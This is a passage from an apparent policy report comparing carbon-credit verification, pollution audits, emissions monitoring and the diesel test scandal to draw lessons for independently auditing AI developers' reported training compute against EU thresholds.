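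Verra looked at the same 95 projects and concluded that four firms had done most of the validations in which problems were found. This doesn't contradict the paper's count of 21 firms, because a firm with one audit counts the same as a firm with fifty. But large firms will appear in almost any big sample. Even a firm that did just 2% of Verra's audits would almost certainly appear in a random draw of 305. Showing that some verifiers are worse than others would require comparing each firm's share of the failed projects with its share of all projects, and neither count does that.

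Verra also points out that the 95 projects are less than 4% of those it has validated. But this share is a minimum because it includes only the projects that somebody has already caught, and it is weak evidence about the other 2,390 or so projects on Verra's register.

Verra has since begun to publish data that might come closer to a failure rate. Its 2025 scorecards for verifiers draw on project reviews, observed audits, sanctions and feedback from accreditation bodies, so they cover ordinary audits as well as scandals. But Verra grades verifiers against its own rules, so the scores won't reveal errors in the methods themselves.

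### Why the cause of failure matters

Verra's better objection is that the study puts very different failures together. Its own explanations of the three groups point to different kinds of error:

| Projects | Verra's explanation | Main kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Cookstoves from the company C-Quest Capital | Alleged fraud by its former chief executive | Input |
| Rice growing in China | Poor work by some verifiers | Input and application, and probably some method |
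| Forest protection | Older methodologies that needed updating | Method |

Coglianese and Giles reply that the reason for the over-crediting doesn't matter to their argument. Whether the cause was crime, a mistake or an unwarranted assumption, the auditors approved credits that the projects didn't deserve. That is enough to refute the claim Coglianese and Giles set out to attack, that auditors guarantee the integrity of credits.

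It isn't enough for someone designing an audit, because the remedies differ. Auditors need evidence from outside the company to deal with forged records, whereas the remedy for a bad methodology is a better one, or an auditor with the power to reject it. The paper puts most of the blame on developers choosing and paying their auditors, and field experiments support its view that this arrangement does harm. But removing the auditors' bias wouldn't correct a bad method. As the climate economist Danny Cullenward told Drilled, weak methodologies make verification "effectively window dressing" whether or not the auditor does a good job.

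Some of the forest audits seem to have gone wrong in ways that a conformity check should have caught. In one case from the editorial, an auditor accepted the developer's rating of zero fire risk after seeing unattended fires across the site. No flaw in the methodology forced the auditor to accept that rating.

Four auditors approved Kariba, a forest project that may have received as many as 30 times the credits it deserved. Giles told the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy that all four were still in business. This case is harder to classify because her figures don't show how much of the excess came from the method and how much from the project's data. Verra blames a "self-acknowledged bad actor".

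### Rice fields in Anhui

The Chinese rice projects show in more detail what verifiers accepted. Flooded rice fields give off methane because bacteria break down plant matter under the water, and draining the fields from time to time reduces these emissions. In 2017 Hefei Luyu, an agricultural company in Anhui province, started a group of projects that would supposedly train farmers to drain their fields and build the ditches they needed. Shell later became the projects' representative and sold or used many of the credits.

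The projects used a methodology from the UN's Clean Development Mechanism for small schemes, which faced lighter checks if they claimed less than 60,000 tonnes a year. Climate Home News (2023) analysed all 37 projects that Verra had registered under it and found that the average claim was 58,200 tonnes, or 97% of the limit. One Shell-linked project claimed 59,990 tonnes. Satellite images showed that some farms in supposedly separate projects were 280 metres apart.

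Verra rejected all 37 projects in August 2024, after a 17-month review. By then 25 of them had received 4.56 million credits. In its announcement, Verra said that the developers hadn't shown that the projects were additional, had overstated their areas and lacked evidence for both the baseline and the work on the ground. It also objected to their small-scale status. Satellite analysis that Verra commissioned from Mantle Labs supported these findings. Verra had wanted an "additional and independent" assessment, although the verifiers were already supposed to have provided an independent one.

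Four verifiers had validated the projects. Climate Home News' *How Shell greenwashed gas with sham Chinese carbon credits* reports that Verra found the verifiers couldn't fully explain how they had checked the developers' information "independently and objectively", so it is unclear what they did beyond reading the documents. When Climate Home News asked why Verra had approved the projects, a spokesperson said that China's COVID restrictions had made on-site investigations impossible (*Verra axing of Shell's rice-farming carbon credits in China fuels integrity fears*). This may excuse some missed visits, but at least three of the four firms were Chinese, and any of them could have written to a local government office without travelling.

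According to the project documents, local agricultural bureaus had managed the construction work. Ecoptima, a carbon credit ratings firm, noticed odd patterns in the projects' data and contacted more than 70 authorities. Some said they had never heard of the projects. The bureau in the city of Tongcheng, where more than 16,000 farmers had supposedly joined, replied that it wasn't part of any such project and held no records of one. Dialogue Earth's *'Phantom' rice projects expose voluntary carbon market failings* concludes from the replies that at least 19 of the 37 projects appear never to have existed.

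Dialogue Earth also interviewed three farmers in the project areas, none of whom had heard of carbon credits. One said the government had lined the local channels with concrete in 2023, five years after the date in the project documents. Three farmers are a small sample of tens of thousands, and a local office might disown a scheme that had become embarrassing. Verra's spokesperson did not say how many of the projects had taken place. Still, the written replies are consistent with Verra's own finding that evidence of the work was missing, and it is hard to see how so many bureaus could have managed construction without knowing about it.

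Verra had started its review around the end of 2022, before the first press investigation, and its early concerns were about additionality, government requirements and the quality of monitoring data. Journalists and Ecoptima then supplied the evidence that many of the projects might be fictional. A critic of the 95-project study said in Accounting Today's *Auditors fail in role of safeguarding carbon offsets* that the market no longer depends on an auditor's yes or no, because ratings now give buyers a scale of risk. Ecoptima's work partly supports him. But a poor rating only warns buyers and doesn't reduce the number of credits a project receives, and companies had already used 1.6 million of the rice credits when Verra cancelled the projects.

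### Which errors the rice projects contained

A ditch that doesn't exist is an input error, and a verifier who discovered it would have been entitled to refuse the claim. But the method would have been flawed even if every ditch had been real. Studies cited by Climate Home News suggest that about 41% of China's rice fields were already being drained in a similar way in 2018, and a 2015 national plan aimed to extend water-saving irrigation to 75% of the irrigated area. Some farmers would have switched without carbon credits, and a verifier can't tell which ones by looking at a ditch. Verra has also said that its replacement methodology will address emissions of nitrous oxide, another greenhouse gas, which draining a field can increase. So an honest project under the old rules could well have received too many credits.

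The problem with the small-scale limit could be classed as an error in the method or in its application. Kazunori Minamikawa, a rice researcher, thought the developer might have split up the fields artificially, but told Climate Home News that "they just follow the current rule". If so, whoever wrote the rule is at fault. Verra treated the small-scale label as a failure to meet its requirements, in which case the verifiers should have challenged it. Either way, a list of the claims would have shown that they were bunched just under the limit. A regulator could look for the same pattern below a threshold for training compute, but only if developers below the threshold had to report.

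### What happened to the verifiers and the credits

Verra gave the four verifiers 15 days to propose how they would prevent a recurrence. It judged their explanations inadequate and suspended them from auditing forestry and farming projects, announcing the suspensions on 25 March (Verra, 2025). The suspension of the German firm TÜV Nord Cert covered only projects in China. All four could return after fixing the problems.

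Verra presents the suspensions as proof that its oversight is rigorous. They do give verifiers some reason to be careful, since a bad audit can lose them work. But the suspensions came about four years after Verra began registering the projects, and they didn't make up for the credits already issued. In January 2025, S&P Global reported that developers had still not compensated for 4.08 million credits, almost 90% of the total issued. Shell's agreement to represent Hefei Luyu's projects had ended in September 2024, shortly after the rejections.

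### When the developer supplies the proof

Another group of Chinese projects may have relied on forged documents. REDD-Monitor's *Verra cancels four tree planting projects in China* describes a complaint to Verra alleging that local authorities had never authorised the projects and that the paperwork might be fake. When Verra investigated, the verifiers couldn't confirm that the documents were authentic. They had therefore approved the projects without establishing whether a basic document was real, though this doesn't prove forgery. The projects had received 4.42 million credits, and buyers had already used 3.1 million. Verra says its procedures now require verifiers to confirm independently that such documents are authentic.

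That change helps with input errors because the verifier has to go to somebody other than the developer. Who chose the documents matters more than how many there are. Drilled describes an Indian project that claimed to have handed out 700,000 to 800,000 LED bulbs but listed only about 20 interviews with users. Twenty interviews could reveal a lot if the verifier picked the users at random from a complete list. If half the bulbs had never reached anyone, the chance of drawing 20 genuine users would be about one in a million. But the documents gave the users' locations only as whole states, such as Uttar Pradesh, so nobody else could find and question them.

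In Germany, oil companies could meet part of their legal duty to cut emissions from fuel by paying for reductions at oil production sites abroad. Fortune (2024) reported that several suppliers of biomethane, a gas made from organic waste, claimed dozens of these projects were fake. Zoltan Elek, the head of one supplier, Landwärme, had passed on to Shell in January 2024 a whistleblower's concern that one supposed oilfield was apparently a chicken farm.

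These accusations come from companies with a commercial interest, since biomethane is another way of meeting the same duty, and they don't establish what the verifiers had looked at. If the chicken farm story is true, though, it is a clear case of input error. There was no project, so nobody would have to estimate what would have happened without it. A site visit, or even a recent satellite image, should have revealed that it didn't exist.

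In both the rice and fuel cases, the people who reported problems had different incentives from the developer and its verifier. They included a ratings firm, a competitor, journalists and a whistleblower. An AI company's rivals would also have a motive to expose a false compute figure, but they can't observe a training run in satellite images. An auditor could write to the data centre's owner or the electricity supplier, as Ecoptima wrote to the agricultural bureaus.

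### How financial auditors check an estimate

Scandals mostly show that a check was missing. They are much less useful for learning what auditors do in an ordinary audit, when nobody is lying and the figure is an estimate. Financial auditors routinely deal with such estimates, for instance when a company values an asset that nobody trades.

Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015) interviewed 24 experienced auditors about complex accounting estimates. The auditors tended to verify management's model piece by piece. They would trace a number to a document, check an assumption against a source and redo the arithmetic, without judging whether the final result was reasonable. They seldom started from their own estimate, although American standards allowed it.

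The researchers traced this largely to the pressures on auditors. The standards also allowed auditors to test management's process, accounting firms built their procedures around the standards, and inspectors checked whether auditors had followed both. An auditor could avoid criticism by showing a document for every input, but one who said the total looked wrong would have had to defend a judgement, often on a subject the firm's valuation specialists understood better.

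Interviews are good evidence of how auditors work and where they stop checking, but interviews with 24 people can't show how many audits end with a reliable figure. Interviewees may also describe what they think they should do rather than what they do. Here, that would probably have made them sound more critical than they were, so the habit could be stronger than the study suggests.

After the 2015 interviews, the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, replaced its standard on auditing estimates. The new standard took effect for financial years ending on or after 15 December 2020 and puts more emphasis on possible bias by management, but auditors can still choose to test the company's own process for making estimates. The change shows that the regulator saw a problem, but the interviews are too early to show whether practice improved.

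Carbon verifiers have even more opportunities to approve every part of a bad estimate. Giles counted more than 100 judgements in a single audit, according to Mongabay, and a verifier could find each of them defensible. Making auditors justify their reasoning may not solve this. Giles told the Kleinman Center about an experiment in which financial auditors became more biased towards their client when they had to explain themselves to a small panel.

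A compute audit that checks each input separately could fail even with only three inputs. Suppose a developer understates its number of chips, its running time and its utilisation by 10% each. An auditor might reasonably attribute each gap to rounding, spare chips or downtime. Because the three inputs are multiplied together, the reported total is 27% too low, so a model trained with 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP is reported at about 9.5 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. The true total is 37% above the reported one, which is outside the 30% margin in the European Commission's guidelines. The auditor would notice only by comparing the reported total with a separate estimate.

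## Field experiments and rules that test reports against measurements

Regulators of ordinary pollution can often have someone return to the chimney or drain and measure again. This makes pollution a good setting for studying how auditors behave when their reports may be checked against a separate measurement.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the readings to the regulator.

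The safeguards were good on paper. An audit team could take on no more than 15 plants a year, a firm had to give up a client after three years, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the plant chose and paid its auditor, just as carbon developers choose and pay theirs. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the experiment, would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

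The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that qualified for these audits. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever they reported.
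3. Engineering colleges went back to the plants unannounced and re-measured a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

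Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements in both groups.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
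| Falsely reported as compliant | 28.8% | 5.4% |

The reform therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. (The last row is a net figure, so it would hide any cases where an auditor wrongly reported a violation.)

Under the old system, auditors reported soot and dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to protect a client would have had no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, so many auditors had probably taken no measurements and written down a number just under the limit.

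Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants in the reformed system, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. This supports Giles and Coglianese's view that how auditors are hired and paid matters more than a few careless firms.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the drop in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

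The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts and many of them were still over the limit. Accurate reports changed plants' behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator often took severe action against plants at more than ten times the limit, but seldom cut off the electricity of a plant slightly over it.

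The size of the fall is less certain than the improvement in reporting. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for much of the fall, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had long records of violations. They put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but call both figures tentative.

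### Which part of the reform worked

Nobody knows how much each reform contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Pay for accuracy may have mattered, since reported pollution jumped when it began at the start of the second year, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors under the old system also reported more accurately after the colleges had re-measured one of their clients, which suggests that the fear of a check mattered.

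The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other, which seems right. If nobody checked the work, an auditor could take a higher fee without doing a better job. Checks alone might do little if plants could still reward lenient auditors with more business. And a randomly assigned auditor won't take samples if the fee doesn't cover the cost.

Governments may copy only some parts of the Gujarat design. India's national audit rules came into force on 29 August 2025 (Down To Earth, *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*) and provide for random assignment of auditors (Policy Circle, *Environment Audit Rules 2025*). Random assignment is an encouraging step, but the Gujarat results don't show what it achieves without surprise re-measurement or independent pay.

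The experiment also tested only one kind of error, false data (input error). The colleges used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, so a fault in those procedures would have affected both sets of readings equally. The reform was able to remove false data because the plants were still running and the colleges could take another sample.

A carbon programme could send a second team to re-measure a forest project's trees, and assigning verifiers at random might stop them from accepting implausible fire ratings. But no team can measure the baseline. In the invented project from the start of the report, where the developer claimed 100 credits, reforms like Gujarat's could lower the figure to the 70 that the method gives on true data, but not to 30, the number of tonnes the project really saved.

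### When the company and the verifier agree

Verifiers' corrections to companies' figures are hard to interpret, as China's early carbon markets show. If corrections get smaller over time, the figures may be getting better, but not necessarily. The frequency of corrections is still an appealing way to judge a verification system because independent re-measurement is expensive.

Before launching a national market, China set up regional pilots in which companies had to hold permits for their carbon dioxide emissions. Each company reported its emissions, and a verifier then checked the fuel invoices, electricity bills and meters, usually in a one-day visit, and produced a second figure. Researchers compared the two figures for 403 organisations in Beijing, including hospitals and universities. The average gap fell from 17% for 2012 to 4% for 2014 and 2015. In Hubei province, where both figures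 were available for only 63 companies, the average gap fell from 6% to 5% in a year, which could be chance.

The researchers attribute the improvement in Beijing mainly to companies learning the rules. They read the verification reports and found that the average number of reporting errors per organisation had fallen from 3.7 to 1.9. Many errors were innocent, such as misreading a meter or leaving out some equipment. A few companies had mixed up their units and reported up to a thousand times too much.

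The researchers could also test for collusion, because Beijing's government chose and paid the verifiers for the first three years, and then companies began choosing and paying their own. The researchers found no sign that companies moved to more lenient verifiers. The government also paid other verifiers to re-check about a third of the companies that year, and found no manipulation.

This is decent evidence that the verifiers weren't corrupt, although it covers only one year of the new arrangement. It is much weaker evidence that the emissions figures were accurate, because the verifiers worked mostly from the companies' own records. Suppose a factory emits 100 tonnes and reports 80, and the verifier spots a missing invoice and corrects the figure to 90. The next year the factory again emits 100 and reports 80, but hides the invoice better, and the verifier accepts 80. The gap between the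 reported and verified figures has disappeared, but the error in the verified figure has doubled from 10 tonnes to 20.

Something similar later happened in the national market, which is separate from the pilots. Dialogue Earth reports that in July 2021 a power plant in Inner Mongolia was found to have doctored the date on tests of its coal's carbon content, which affected permits for at least a million tonnes. The environment ministry also accused a consultancy of tampering with clients' inspection reports, according to S&P Global. A verifier comparing such a company's emissions report with its laboratory certificates could have found that they matched.

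### How American power plants measure their emissions

The US Acid Rain Program relies much less on paperwork. Congress created it in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide from power plants, which must hold a permit for every ton they emit. Coal-fired plants measure the gas with continuous emission monitoring systems, which record its concentration and flow in the chimney every hour. The technical rules, reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller in *Appendix A to Part 75* (2023), require the instruments to be placed where their readings are "directly representative of the total emissions".

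Instruments drift, so the rules also require regular comparisons with a second measurement. EPA's *Summary of Part 75 Administrative Processes* (2009) lists these tests as annual or semiannual. Testers measure the same gas with an approved reference method and compare at least nine pairs of readings. They then calculate:

relative accuracy = (average difference + allowance for chance) ÷ average reference reading

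Each difference is the reference reading minus the monitor reading, and the formula ignores the sign of the average difference. The allowance for chance grows as the differences vary more. A lower result is better, and the usual limit is 10%. A plant that achieves 7.5% or less needs to run the test only once a year, which gives it a reason to do better than 10%.

If the reference readings average 500 parts per million, the plant's monitor averages 480, and the allowance for chance is 12, then the relative accuracy is (20 + 12) ÷ 500, or 6.4%, and the monitor passes. But the average difference of 20 exceeds the allowance of 12, so the monitor reads low by more than chance would explain.

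The plant can't keep that advantage even though the monitor has passed. The rule reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Out of control periods and adjustment for system bias* requires the plant to either fix the cause or multiply its readings by a correction factor. Here the factor is 1 + 20 ÷ 480, so every later reading rises by about 4%. The rule requires no correction for a monitor that reads high, since overreporting harms only the plant.

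The American rule permits random error in a monitor but removes consistent error in the plant's favour, which a simple tolerance would allow. Under the European Commission's guidelines for AI models, for example, a developer's estimate can be as much as 23% below the true amount of compute and still fall within the permitted margin, and the developer does not have to correct for a method that always underestimates.

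True emissions can't be known exactly. EPA's *An Operator's Guide to Eliminating Bias in CEM Systems* (2015) acknowledges that the true value of a physical quantity "is rarely known", and that testers treat the reference method's result as the truth. The reference method can also be wrong. In 1999, EPA added new reference methods for gas flow after power companies complained that the old one read too high in chimneys where the gas swirls.

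Still, this kind of reference method is a much better standard than a carbon methodology. It measures the same gas in the same chimney, and engineers can test it against other instruments. When the old flow method read too high, they could show the error and fix it.

The plant normally hires the testers itself, so the conflict of interest remains. But testers have less room to be generous than carbon verifiers, because the rules fix the procedure, the number of readings and the calculation. A tester who wanted to help a client would have to falsify a measurement, which is riskier than accepting a favourable assumption.

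### What to report when data are missing

A plant could also try to lower its reported emissions by switching off the monitor when its emissions are high. The rules discourage this by making the plant fill the gaps with substitute values, which become less favourable as more data go missing. eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures*, the government's online text, gives this scale for sulphur dioxide:

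| Share of operating hours with valid data | What the plant must report for a missing hour |
|---|---|
| 95% or more | In gaps of up to 24 hours, the average of the hours just before and after. In longer gaps, that average or the level that 90% of recent readings fall below, whichever is higher |
| 90% to 95% | In gaps of up to 8 hours, the average of the hours just before and after. In longer gaps, that average or the level that 95% of recent readings fall below, whichever is higher |
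| 80% to 90% | The highest recent reading |
| Below 80% | The maximum potential concentration |

"Recent" means the last 720 hours of valid data. A plant might usually record 400 parts per million, with a highest recent reading of 700 and a maximum potential concentration of 2,000. If its valid data fell below 80%, it would have to report 2,000 for each missing hour, five times its usual reading. Plants can avoid these substitutions by running a certified backup monitor.

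In the top band, a plant that runs all year could lose up to 438 hours of data, or 5%, and report ordinary averages for all of them if each gap were short. It could in theory time those gaps for its dirtiest hours, but the advantage is limited because further gaps would soon push it into a harsher band.

Harsh defaults have a more serious weakness, which is that they give companies a reason to fabricate missing data. In China's national carbon market, power companies that had not tested their coal had to assume a high carbon content, which meant surrendering more permits. S&P Global quotes the environment ministry's finding that the consultancy knew some clients had not kept their coal samples and advised them to prepare fake ones. A harsh default therefore works only if somebody can tell real records from forged ones.

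The American rules allow a plant's emissions to be calculated from its inputs or operating characteristics instead of measured directly, but the system that does so must first pass statistical tests for precision and bias, according to the section reprinted by CustomsMobile. Developers estimate training compute in much the same way, from the size of a model or the hours its chips ran, but no AI law requires them to show first that the estimate matches a direct count.

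### The European emissions trading system

Most of the effort in Europe's carbon market goes into the quality of the data used to calculate emissions. Most plants there don't measure carbon dioxide in the chimney, but calculate it by multiplying the amount of fuel they burn by its carbon content. This works well because nearly all the carbon in the fuel leaves as carbon dioxide, and the calculation doesn't require an estimate of what emissions would have been otherwise.

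The rules limit how uncertain the inputs can be. For the amount of fuel burned, the limit ranges from 7.5% under the loosest standard to 1.5% under the strictest. The largest emitters must normally meet the strictest standard unless they can show that doing so is technically infeasible or would cost too much. Under that standard, the operator of a plant that burns a million tonnes of coal a year should know the amount to within 15,000 tonnes.

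These limits set the quality of measurement that the plant promises, based on its scales and meters and how it maintains them. American testers check chimney monitors against a separate measurement, but nobody routinely checks the plant's annual total that way, and a company with excellent scales can still leave a delivery out of its records.

The verifier is responsible for finding the missing delivery. It must reach reasonable assurance that the report is free of material misstatement, with a materiality threshold of 5% for most plants and 2% for those that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year. It also checks the information used in the uncertainty calculations. The company chooses and pays the verifier, as in the market for carbon credits.

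A public authority approves each plant's monitoring plan, but a verifier who finds that the plant is breaking the EU's monitoring rules must report it despite that approval. This duty goes further than anything the carbon crediting programmes require, and a verifier of carbon credits would normally treat the registry's approval as settling the matter. The European verifier can question a plant's approved method but can't reject the EU's own rules.

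Dialogue Earth's *Better data key to success of China carbon market* recommends that China look to the European system, but notes that the European system had major fraud cases in its early years. The best-known cases involved tax fraud and stolen permits, so they aren't evidence of false emissions reports. However, the lack of a famous reporting scandal doesn't prove that the reports are accurate, particularly when few people outside the companies re-measure anything.

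### Diesel cars in the laboratory and on the road

Under European rules for diesel cars, regulators measured emissions accurately but in the wrong place. Before a new model went on sale, a laboratory ran it on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds and measured its exhaust. The cars met the limits in the laboratory, but on the road they emitted several times as much nitrogen oxide, which harms people's lungs.

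Germany's environment agency published the first three averages below in 2017. The last one is a rough figure from later measurements.

| Type of diesel car | Laboratory limit (mg per km) | Average on the road (mg per km) | Road average ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 4 | 250 | 674 | 2.7 |
| Euro 5 | 180 | 906 | 5.0 |
| Euro 6, before on-road testing | 80 | 507 | 6.3 |
| Euro 6, after on-road testing began | 80 | about 50 | 0.6 |

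The laboratory limit fell by more than a quarter between Euro 4 and Euro 5, but road emissions rose. Test results alone would have made the policy look successful.

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to diesel cars and drove them on American roads. One Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the US limit. In September 2015, the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained software that recognised the laboratory test and turned up the emission controls. Many other manufacturers sold cars whose emission controls worked much less well in cold weather or at speeds that the test didn't include.

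In this report's terms, this was method error, with cheating that exploited it. The laboratory measured the exhaust emissions correctly, but the result did not represent normal driving as it was supposed to. More careful laboratory work would not have helped, because the car behaved differently during the test.

From September 2017, the EU also required new models to pass a test on public roads with portable instruments attached. Regulators at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams per kilometre, and later reduced this to 1.43 times, or 114 milligrams. The margin was meant to allow for the portable instruments' lower precision and to give manufacturers time to adapt.

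Average road emissions then fell by about 90%. The laboratory limit stayed at 80 milligrams throughout, so a stricter limit can't explain the drop. This isn't a controlled experiment, and manufacturers were already improving their exhaust treatment after the scandal. Still, the on-road test seems to have reduced road emissions, which three rounds of tighter laboratory limits had failed to do.

The road test covers only set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, and a car can still emit more outside them, such as on a very cold morning or with an aggressive driver. The test also covers only certain pollutants. Fuel meters in cars registered in 2021 showed that petrol and diesel models emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official laboratory test, and plug-in hybrids about three and a half times as much. The gap was larger for plug-in hybrids because the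 official calculation assumed that owners would charge them far more often than they did.

### What carries over to training compute

Reporting training compute is more like reporting power plant emissions than claiming carbon credits, because an AI developer near a threshold, like a power plant, wants a low figure. Rules that correct low readings upwards or replace missing data with high values would therefore counter the incentive to under-report compute. A carbon credit programme would instead need to adjust claimed credits downwards.

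The biggest practical difference between auditing factories and auditing training compute is timing. The colleges in Gujarat could visit ten days after the auditor because the factory was still operating much as before. Once a training run ends, the chips are used for other work, and an auditor has to rely on records made during the run or repeat part of it. Verifying compute therefore requires something more like the chimney monitor, which is already in place when the emissions happen.

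Compute also lacks an accepted reference method. EPA can test a monitor because engineers agree on another way to measure the gas. The two usual formulas for compute can't check each other in this way because they often share the developer's inputs. If those inputs are false, the results can still agree, just as a Chinese power company's report agreed with its forged certificates. Before testing developers' reports, a regulator would have to settle on a trusted way to count operations.

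Even then, the count wouldn't show which operations the developer may leave out. A ton of sulphur dioxide counts regardless of what the plant was doing when it burned the coal, but some of the EU's exclusions for compute depend on the developer's purpose, which a meter can't record.

The diesel case shows the risk of tests that developers can anticipate. An auditor might, for instance, measure a cluster's speed in a short trial and use the result to estimate the total compute for a three-month training run. If the developer knew the date of the trial, it could run the chips unusually slowly that day, and the auditor would measure their speed correctly but underestimate the total.

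Sampling also works less well when there are few cases. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, so a 20% sample gave regulators many readings and a fair picture of each auditor's accuracy. If only ten training runs a year came close to a threshold, a 20% sample would cover two. An auditor who handled one of the ten would have a four-in-five chance of avoiding a check that year, and a regulator could learn little from a single comparison anyway. It would make more sense to re-check all ten.

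## Ways to measure training compute independently of the developer

Re-checking a training run helps only if the second figure comes from evidence that the developer doesn't control. Erben and colleagues, who concede that comparing a developer's disclosures can't expose fraud, say that a direct check would require the regulator or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware. (They wrote as outside experts, so this isn't the official position of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission body that published their study.)

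Two works started much of the discussion about better evidence. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, that developers keep records showing how they trained it, and that governments track who buys the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argued that companies that rent out chips could keep records, identify their customers and account for the compute they sell.

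| Evidence | What it records | Whom the auditor must trust | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud records | Chips rented, hours, network traffic | The cloud company | Records exist for billing; their use in compute audits is a proposal |
| Electricity | Energy delivered to a site or a chip | Whoever controls the meter | Meters are standard; converting their readings to FLOP is at the research stage |
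| Counters and logs on chips | Power, temperature, memory use, clock speed | Whoever controls the chip's software | Ordinary counters are in use; tamper-resistant ones are a proposal |
| Signed hardware reports | Which software and workload a chip loaded | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Proposal |
| Re-running samples | Saved weights, data and code | The developer, for complete records | Proposal |
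| Performance | Scores on tests | Nobody, if the test questions stay secret | Proposal, based on published statistical trends |

Most of these can test a run that the developer has declared. Showing that it declared every run is a separate and harder problem.

### What a cloud company knows

Many AI developers rent chips from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. For billing, these companies record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Multiplying the chip-hours by the chips' peak speed gives the most operations they could have performed. If a developer rented 1,000 H100s for 30 days, the maximum is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP at the chip's 16-bit speed and 5.1 × 10^24 at its 8-bit speed. Both are below the EU threshold of 10^25, so an auditor can tell without any information from the developer that the rented chips can't have reached it.

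The records are less useful for a larger customer. A customer that rents 10,000 H100s for 60 days can perform at most 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 16-bit precision. The developer might report 9 × 10^24 and explain that the chips ran at 40% of peak speed and spent more than half their time on experiments or serving users. The bill is consistent with both that explanation and a training run well above the threshold.

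According to Erben and colleagues, cloud data also gives only an upper bound on the size of a training run, whether an auditor assumes a level of utilisation or estimates activity more precisely from the traffic between chips. The type of hardware offers some further evidence, because a customer who rents tens of thousands of chips with very fast connections between them is probably training a large model.

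Cloud records also help less when the developer and the cloud company are closely integrated or the same firm. Google, for example, trains its models on its own chips in its own data centres, so its billing records would be another disclosure from the developer.

The technical work should be manageable, since cloud companies already collect much of the data. The law is more difficult because, as Erben and colleagues estimate, about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version in which developers ask their cloud companies for the data and offer it as proof of compliance. Financial auditors do something similar when they ask a client's bank to confirm a balance. The voluntary version would suit a small developer who wants to show that it is far below the threshold, but a developer with something to hide could choose not to ask.

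### From electricity to FLOP

Developers subject to the EU rules must already document a model's "known or estimated" energy consumption. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators use energy data to work out how long the chips ran, and compare the resulting compute estimate with the developer's. The conversion is:

training compute = (E ÷ W) × 3,600 × H × U

E is the energy in watt-hours and W is the power each chip draws in watts, so E ÷ W is the number of chip-hours. Multiplying by 3,600 converts chip-hours to chip-seconds. H and U are peak speed and utilisation, as in the ordinary hardware-based estimate.

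*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a Swiss open model, gives enough information to try this out. The developers estimate that training the larger version, with 70 billion parameters, took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. They also estimate that the chips used 5 GWh, assuming each drew 560 watts. The auditor has to supply the other two inputs. I'll assume a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, the same as an H100's, and utilisation of 40%.

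1. 5 billion watt-hours ÷ 560 watts = 8.9 million chip-hours.
2. At full speed, the chips would perform 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP in that time.
3. At 40% utilisation, they would perform 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP.

The result is almost twice the developers' figure and puts the model above the EU threshold, while their figure puts it below. One reason for the gap is that the 5 GWh covers 90 days on 4,096 chips, including overheads, whereas the main run logged only about 6 million chip-hours, excluding failures and downtime. At 560 watts per chip, those hours come to 3.36 GWh. The other reason is that the assumed utilisation of 40% is too high, since the logged hours and the reported FLOP imply about 32%.

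Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each matters:

| Changed assumption | Result (FLOP) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.27 × 10^25 | |
| Energy of 3.36 GWh | 8.5 × 10^24 | −33% |
| Power of 660 watts, the chips' configured limit | 1.08 × 10^25 | −15% |
| Utilisation of 20% | 6.4 × 10^24 | −50% |
| Utilisation of 60% | 1.91 × 10^25 | +50% |
| Peak speed for 8-bit numbers | 2.5 × 10^25 | +100% |

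The example tests only the conversion, because the 5 GWh is calculated from an assumed power draw. A real audit would start with a meter reading. If the meter covers the whole site, the auditor has to subtract the energy used by cooling and other equipment.

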